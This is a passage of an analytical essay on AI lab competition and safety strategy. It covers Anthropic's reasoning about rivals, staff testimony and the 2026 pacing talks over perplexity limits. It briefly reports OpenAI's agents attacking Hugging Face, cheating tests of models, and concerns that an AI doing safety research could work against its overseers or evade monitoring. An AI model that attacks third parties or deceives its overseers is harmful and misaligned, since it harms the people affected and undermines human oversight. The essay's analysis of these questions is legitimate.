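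The remark about second place is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's later statement that a race to the top still works to some extent when a lab is behind. If safety were impossible from second place, every lab with a safety mission would have to try to lead.

### xAI and SSI

The pause letter that Musk signed in March 2023 covered only models more powerful than GPT-4. xAI launched its first model, Grok, in early November. Grok was weaker than GPT-4, so training it did not break the letter's terms. But a pause by the leaders would have helped a newcomer catch up, so Musk could have signed out of fear of AI, self-interest or both. xAI has no public record of restraint that required a sacrifice comparable to Anthropic's or OpenAI's in 2026.

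SSI tried to avoid the contest over releases by not selling products before it reached superintelligence. This gives rivals one less reason to rush their own releases, but it also leaves them without a safety practice to copy, and outsiders can't tell how fast SSI is moving. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that SSI might release something earlier after all, partly because he saw value in people encountering powerful AI.

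### Belief or money?

On 19 November, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Investors who want growth would push a lab to move quickly regardless of what its founders believed about rivals. The table compares four kinds of decision with what we would expect from each motive.

| Decision | Plain optimism | Comparative safety belief | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
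| **Refusing to stop alone** | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| **Offering to stop if rivals do** | Not expected | Expected if the lab also fears its own AI | Possible, since an offer costs little if rivals refuse |
| **Slowing when ahead** | Not expected | Expected if the lead is secure | Possible, to protect a reputation |
| **Slowing after a rival's safety failure** | Not expected | Not expected if the rival may go first | Possible, to head off regulation |

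We therefore can't infer a lab's motive from its refusal to stop alone. Offers of joint restraint, such as the one Amodei and Hassabis made in January 2026, are evidence against plain optimism, as are the pretraining delay and the decision to withhold Mythos. But these actions mainly show that a lab's leaders fear disaster. Someone who thought every lab equally dangerous would make the same offer and might slow down even more readily.

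The most revealing case is Amodei's reaction to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In Tan's model, a founder who learns that a rival is less safe than expected perceives a wider safety gap and has more reason to go first. Amodei instead gave the attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down. He rejected the idea that it was one company's failure and said every frontier lab should act as if it had happened to them. He treated it as evidence about how hard AI is to control, which lowers a founder's confidence in their own lab as well as the rival's.

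In February, Anthropic treated the prospect of careless rivals as a reason to keep going, but in September it treated an actual failure by one as a reason to slow down. OpenAI's pause in August may help explain the change, because restraint is easier when a rival shows some willingness to join in. The incidents had also affected several labs, including Anthropic, so the labs could have been reacting more to the incidents than to one another.

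Decisions that cost money are the best way to distinguish belief from the pursuit of profit, though the costs are hard to judge in advance. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, but Claude then rose to the top of Apple's download charts. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the pretraining delay. One day's price movement can have many causes, but investors did not obviously punish the delay, and Anthropic could not have counted on that when it made the decision.

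Meta had no safety-motivated founder when it began releasing its Llama models in February 2023, so a company can compete at the frontier without believing it is safer than its rivals. SSI attracted billions of dollars without a product, so current revenue isn't necessary either. Every lab that holds the belief also has investors, so comparing labs only partly separates the influence of one from the other.

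Commercial pressure and the belief that one's own lab is safer are also linked. A founder may start a lab because they distrust its rivals, then take money and sign computing contracts that only rapid growth can pay for. Amodei called Anthropic's computing deals ordinary business. If he is right, commercial pressure explains those deals, but the belief that Anthropic would be safer than its rivals may still explain why it was founded.

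### Without these labs

The Pentagon dispute is an unusually clear example of a rival stepping in when one lab steps back. Hours after the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics said its agreement left broad room for military use. But replacing a lab as one customer's supplier is easier than replacing it at the frontier.

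Without OpenAI, Google would probably have released a chatbot later. It announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but largely kept it from the public until competition from ChatGPT pushed the company to release it. Google might still have continued improving such models in private, so ChatGPT's effect on releases is clearer than its effect on capabilities.

Without Anthropic, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI, which would then have been stronger and had more safety-minded staff. ChatGPT might also have launched later. xAI and SSI joined a race that already had several competitors. In Gan's model, a late entrant speeds up the race only a little, so the effect of xAI's entry depends more on whether its own models are dangerous. xAI's poor safety ratings make it hard to defend as a safer replacement for any other lab.

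Anthropic's best evidence of a good effect on rivals is its scaling policy. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. The frameworks also shaped laws in California, New York and the European Union. But governments may deserve part of the credit, because OpenAI's framework came three months after Anthropic's and DeepMind's came eight months after it, and the British government was already asking labs to publish their safety policies in the autumn of 2023, before its international summit on AI safety. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

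RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggests why Anthropic's leaders think stopping now wouldn't help. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly and 60% if anyone else does. Stopping while others continue would then seem to lower the chance of a good outcome. But the example leaves out the effect of Anthropic's presence on its rivals. If Anthropic has an even chance of leading, staying in the race gives a 70% chance of a good outcome. Leaving would be better if it let the others slow down enough to raise their chance from 60% to more than 70%.

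There is a strong case that these labs accelerated the field. Anthropic's existence may have hurried the release of ChatGPT, which set off a public contest, and Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up everyone else. The best reply is that the early acceleration did little harm. Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. On this view, if the labs brought everything forward by a year, researchers lost a year of work with weak models but kept the more useful years that followed.

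That reply is somewhat persuasive about safety research, but less so about legislation, because legislators could have used the extra year to prepare. It also doesn't justify what has happened since. By Amodei's own argument, time became far more valuable once models were powerful enough to study, and METR found that Anthropic improved its models twice as fast during that period.

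## Testimony from staff and critics about trust between labs

Outsiders can see a lab's releases and published policies but rarely hear the reasons staff give one another for them. A few people who have worked at Anthropic have described those reasons publicly. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team there until about August 2026, gave the fullest account of how a lab's low opinion of its rivals could make it move faster.

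### Zarkesh's argument

Zarkesh published a letter to his former colleagues on 26 November and updated it on 1 December. He starts with the belief that helped draw him to the company, that Anthropic is likelier than its competitors to do good in the world, and traces where it can lead:

1. If Anthropic is likelier to do good, there is a strong altruistic case for keeping it ahead.
2. Safety measures that might cost it the lead then face a high bar, and compromises that keep it at the frontier become easier to justify.
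3. The case for keeping it ahead also depends on other labs being unfit to lead. The more charitably Anthropic's staff judge those labs, the harder it is to justify Anthropic's own speed on safety grounds.
4. The company therefore has an incentive to keep a low opinion of its rivals' intentions, especially those of Altman and OpenAI.

Individuals feel the same pressure. Zarkesh writes that people who think of themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. He didn't see how much of his own reasoning was motivated until he had left.

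He supports the second step by describing how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company had early doubts about capabilities research, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Later it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as desirable. He also cites the dropped promise to pause, and Anthropic's decision to end zero data retention, under which it doesn't store a business customer's data, which it then reversed. A company that cared only about revenue could have made all these changes. Zarkesh adds an insider's view that well-meaning people found such compromises easy to justify.

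The third step follows from the earlier break-even calculation, where a new lab had a one-in-three chance of leading and a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it led. If its presence adds 3 percentage points of risk, the lab lowers the total only if its rival's chance of causing a catastrophe is above 24%. Leaders who estimate the rival's risk at 30% can justify staying in the race, but not if new evidence lowers their estimate to 22%, even though the world has become safer.

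A plain optimist, who expects AI to be safe in anyone's hands, loses nothing by taking a rival's safety work at face value. They may see no need for an agreement to slow down, but they have no special reason to think a rival would break one. Zarkesh's argument therefore suggests that distrust can speed up AI by preventing labs from agreeing to slow down, an effect that plain optimism doesn't have.

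Amodei describes a race to the top, in which he counts it as a success when rivals copy Anthropic's practices. A company that wanted to flatter itself could therefore exaggerate its rivals' progress on safety as easily as deny it. But that progress would mainly justify what Anthropic has already done, and it would weaken the safety argument for staying ahead from now on.

Zarkesh thinks Anthropic selects for altruistic staff and leaders, and he is confident that Amodei cares immensely about the world. He praises the company's alignment research, its work with politicians, the precedents it has set for transparency and its efforts to make people aware of AI's risks. He also calls its recent steps to slow down meaningful sacrifices.

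He still finds Anthropic's overall effect hard to defend. He thinks it sped up the race by pushing the frontier itself and by pressuring OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. In his view, it also helped Chinese developers, who trained their models on the outputs of Anthropic's. He is more concerned that its hostile view of competitors and China has held back cooperation. He doesn't ask Anthropic to close, and thinks it could do a lot of good without assuming the worst of its rivals.

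The fourth step is the hardest to check, and Zarkesh offers it as a worry. An incentive to think badly of a rival doesn't prove that the incentive shaped anyone's opinion, or that the low opinion is wrong. He accepts that Anthropic has historical reasons to distrust OpenAI, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026). Some of Anthropic's founders had watched OpenAI's leaders closely for years, and could have formed a low opinion of them before they had their own company to justify.

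### One researcher who left and one who joined

Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that his posts about resigning reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

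His account of Anthropic closely matches the belief that one's own lab is safer than its rivals, while his account of OpenAI is closer to plain optimism. If he is right, the two beliefs led the labs to behave in much the same way. He didn't say which lab was moving faster, so we can't tell from his testimony which belief speeds up development more.

Coxon's description of OpenAI doesn't fit everyone there. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Hubinger, who publicly supported Coxon, chose to stay at Anthropic and said he believed the company was trying its best.

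Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk for years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, shared most of Coxon's fears and joined Anthropic anyway. He explained why in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025). He thought AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He also thought that Anthropic itself might play an important part in such a disaster, and that no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

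Carlsmith also thought that the benefits of superintelligence, such as better medicine, did not yet justify the risk. In his view, the only viable justification for trying to build it was that someone else might build it instead. He thought a wiser and better-coordinated world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to do what they were all doing.

Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he thought he could help design Claude's character and that the company probably does more good than harm. He expected it to be unusually willing to do things that frontier companies are well placed to do, such as sharing evidence of danger or supporting the right regulation. He felt worse about the field when he imagined it without Anthropic, though he noted that the comparison has to include what its staff would be doing instead. He was also wary of any defence of Anthropic that relied on it doing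 good in ways that would cripple its business.

Carlsmith argued that Anthropic could not expect a voluntary pause to make all its competitors hold back, because some profess beliefs that suggest they would charge ahead whatever anyone else did. He thought there might still come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and wished he were more confident that it would. Coxon was more hopeful ten months later. By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he thought this had made agreements between American labs more viable. He and Carlsmith disagree largely about how rivals would respond to restraint, which is also the assumption on which Tan's model differs from Fudenberg and Koh's.

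In his post, Carlsmith also gives his impression that he worried substantially more about misalignment than the typical person at Anthropic, which complicates the picture of the company as frightened people who trust only themselves. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, an outsider's outline of the thinking behind the company's strategy, begins with the belief that aligning superintelligence is probably not that hard. If both accounts are right, Anthropic's staff believe their lab is safer than its rivals and are also somewhat optimistic about alignment, and both beliefs may contribute to the company's speed.

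### A statement by staff at rival labs

By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies. The copy of its signatory list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki, Carlsmith and Coxon.

More than half of the signatories worked outside Anthropic, which weakens the claim that only Anthropic's staff take the problem seriously. Only 18 signatories worked for employers other than the four largest, so few can have come from xAI or SSI. The list is therefore stronger evidence that OpenAI's staff take the problem seriously than that xAI's do.

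Signing a statement is easy compared with slowing down, although 267 people signed anonymously, so some may have expected signing to harm them. It is even easier for leaders to agree with each other. Trent (2026) notes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that when Amodei called for the industry to slow down in September, Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed within hours. Trent suspects that slowing frontier development would mostly protect the companies already at the frontier.

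### The witnesses' own stakes

Only a few people have described Anthropic's culture in public, all of them by choice. Zarkesh says not many people leave the company, which could mean that most staff are satisfied, that they have shares they don't want to lose, or that the company attracts people who already agree with it.

People who leave a lab can reason as selectively as people who stay. After resigning, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, AI safety researchers and journalists, which strengthened the doubts that had led him to quit. These conversations may have corrected his old biases or given him new ones. Someone who gives up a job on principle also has a motive to believe the principle was right.

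People who stay have financial stakes. Carlsmith listed several things about joining that could distort his judgement, including equity, pressure over what he said in public and the risk of an echo chamber. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Ivan Vendrov (2026), who worked there in a junior role in 2022 and 2023, recalls a recruiter asking if he would pledge to give away two-thirds of his equity, as all the co-founders had. Many of the most committed staff may have made such pledges, which give them another altruistic reason to want the company ahead, because its growth also funds good causes.

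Vendrov warns that he wrote little down at the time and that confidentiality agreements limited what he could share. The early culture he remembers may also have faded. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, relays a report that Amodei worried new staff were not joining for the mission.

The most credible testimony goes against the witness's own interest. Carlsmith had little to gain by telling his future colleagues that their company might help to cause human extinction, nor did Zarkesh by praising a company he was criticising. Coxon, Zarkesh and Carlsmith also agree on the main point, that people at Anthropic justify building dangerous AI by comparing themselves with those who would otherwise build it. But they can report only what their colleagues said, not what they privately believe, and at a company whose mission is safety, people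 might offer this justification whether they are motivated by fear or ambition.

### The case for and against the strategy

CA23's essay from late November sets out the case for Anthropic's strategy before attacking it. CA23 infers from the company's behaviour that Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and will then pause and spend its lead on alignment research. The inferred plan ends with Anthropic letting AI improve itself much further and gambling on a "pivotal act", a single step that changes the world so much that nobody can later build a dangerous AI.

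CA23 gives six arguments in the strategy's favour, and they rely on quite different beliefs.

| Argument for Anthropic's strategy | Belief it relies on most |
|---|---|
| **Lasting safety from extinction is very hard to achieve, and few other plans are fully worked out** | The alternatives are poor |
| **If the risk of misalignment is negligible, the strategy may be the best available** | Plain optimism |
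| **People today are not very moral, which might justify Anthropic in gathering power** | Anthropic would use power better than others |
| **Anthropic's current models are less misaligned than OpenAI's in ordinary ways** | Anthropic is safer |
| **Commercial success gives a company influence over policy** | Anthropic would use influence well |
| **Anthropic has probably improved its competitors' practices** | Rivals follow good examples |

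CA23 calls the fourth argument obvious, but neither Gray Swan's cheating tests nor the UK AI Security Institute's incident clearly favours Anthropic over OpenAI.

CA23 first objects that Anthropic will have a lead of less than a month to use for safety work. In Gan's model, a month of safety work at the normal rate cuts later danger by 8%. If it cut a lab's overall risk by the same proportion, a one-month lead would reduce a 15% risk to 13.8%. The strategy works much better if AI can do the safety research. At ten times the normal rate, the same month would reduce the risk to about 6.5%.

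Carlsmith had already described the best plan he knew of in similar terms, as either getting lucky or getting AI to solve the problem. He thought people would find it increasingly hard to evaluate the AI's output, and that the AI might be working against them. So faster research by a model nobody can check may reduce the danger much less than these figures suggest.

A different coalition attacked the company in *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before its shares went on sale. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They said it used "safety branding" to win over investors, staff and the public, had quietly weakened its safety pledges, and had lobbied for self-serving regulation. They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, said in *Anthropic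 is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed because the company's image did not match its conduct.

This charge is about whether Anthropic is safe in absolute terms. The statement's introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and that it singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. A reader could accept the whole statement and still think Anthropic is safer than OpenAI or xAI. Replying that its rivals are worse would answer the charge of misleading branding only if the branding claims no more than that Anthropic is better than they are.

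The word "quietly" is partly fair. Anthropic announced and defended its February revision openly, but Carlsmith's post records complaints about an earlier, less noticed change. That change narrowed a requirement to protect models from being stolen, so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to them.

The signatories don't share a view of AI risk. Soares and Tegmark want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now. Guillaume Verdon, who heads a computing company and is known online as Beff Jezos, belongs to a movement that favours faster progress, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, runs another AI company. Some signatories therefore had a commercial reason to damage Anthropic's reputation. That such a varied group signed is better evidence that Anthropic's branding annoys people than that they agree on what a safe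 company would do.

### The pacing talks as a test

Zarkesh wrote his letter while the labs were discussing how to slow down, and he thought distrust would do the most harm in those talks. If he is right, Anthropic probably found it hard to welcome a good proposal from OpenAI.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Perplexity is another way of expressing this loss. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower number. Pachocki proposed that developers use perplexity as a shared measure. He acknowledged that publishing the figures would help competitors judge where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify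 it.

Zarkesh called this "a true olive branch", because labs guard such data closely and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agreed that OpenAI gave up something real by disclosing it. Amodei gave the disclosure one sentence in an essay of about 4,000 words on pacing, which Zarkesh found dismissive. According to 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026), the sentence was friendly, and in it Amodei welcomed the disclosure as a step towards a yardstick for capabilities.

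Anthropic gave a fuller answer twelve days after Pachocki's post. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve, called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and said he was eager to collaborate. According to Kaplan, Pachocki had suggested that each lab adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross one until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough.

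Kaplan argued that loss has three weaknesses as the basis for a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises:

- **It misses later training.** Reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to carry out tasks, can make it much more capable without changing its loss.
- **Labs can move the number.** The result depends on how a lab sets up training and formats the test.
- **It could redirect the race.** A limit on loss would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

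The figures are evidence of the first weakness. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137, while its o3 had a loss of about 0.902 and scored 149. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

Independent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open-weight models, which anyone can download, those with equally good base models gained capability 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier. If this held for the leading labs, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so halving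 its speed would roughly restore the earlier pace.

The table compares three explanations for each part of the exchange.

| Step | Distrust | Technical judgement | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI published its loss** | Poor fit, since it helped competitors | Good fit, since loss predicts a model's strength | Possible, if a limit on loss would suit OpenAI |
| **Amodei gave it one sentence** | Possible | Possible, since he was proposing a framework of his own | Possible |
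| **Kaplan objected to loss as a limit** | Partial fit | Good fit | Possible, if other measures would suit Anthropic |
| **Kaplan published Anthropic's loss** | Poor fit | Good fit | Possible, since silence would have looked bad |

Distrust of rivals could explain only one of Kaplan's three objections, that labs can manipulate the number. That objection matters more to someone who expects labs to do so than to someone who trusts them. The other two would apply even if every lab were honest. Zarkesh had made a similar technical point himself, calling loss only a very rough indicator of the harm a model can cause.

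Commercial interest is harder to rule out. Zarkesh thought OpenAI might well expect a limit based on perplexity to favour it, and that every lab's preferences would partly reflect its competitive position. Each lab measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast each lab's loss falls but not how low it is, and can't tell which lab a shared limit would stop first.

This evidence counts against the simple form of Zarkesh's prediction. Anthropic's chief science officer answered a rival's disclosure with his own in under two weeks. Public criticism may have helped prompt his disclosure, since Zarkesh's letter had appeared eight days earlier. But Zarkesh also expected reasonable arguments against almost any way of pacing, and thought that even Anthropic might struggle to separate them from its competitive interests. That makes his explanation hard to refute, because a sound objection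 looks the same whether it comes from a trusting lab or a suspicious one.

How Anthropic treats the measures it prefers would be more revealing. Kaplan wants to combine several, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Labs could game some of these as well, and the last would require Anthropic to reveal more than it let METR publish in November. Agreeing to a limit would also be a much bigger sacrifice than publishing a curve. If Anthropic accepted a limit that would stop its own models before OpenAI's, it would be hard to argue that distrust governs its decisions.
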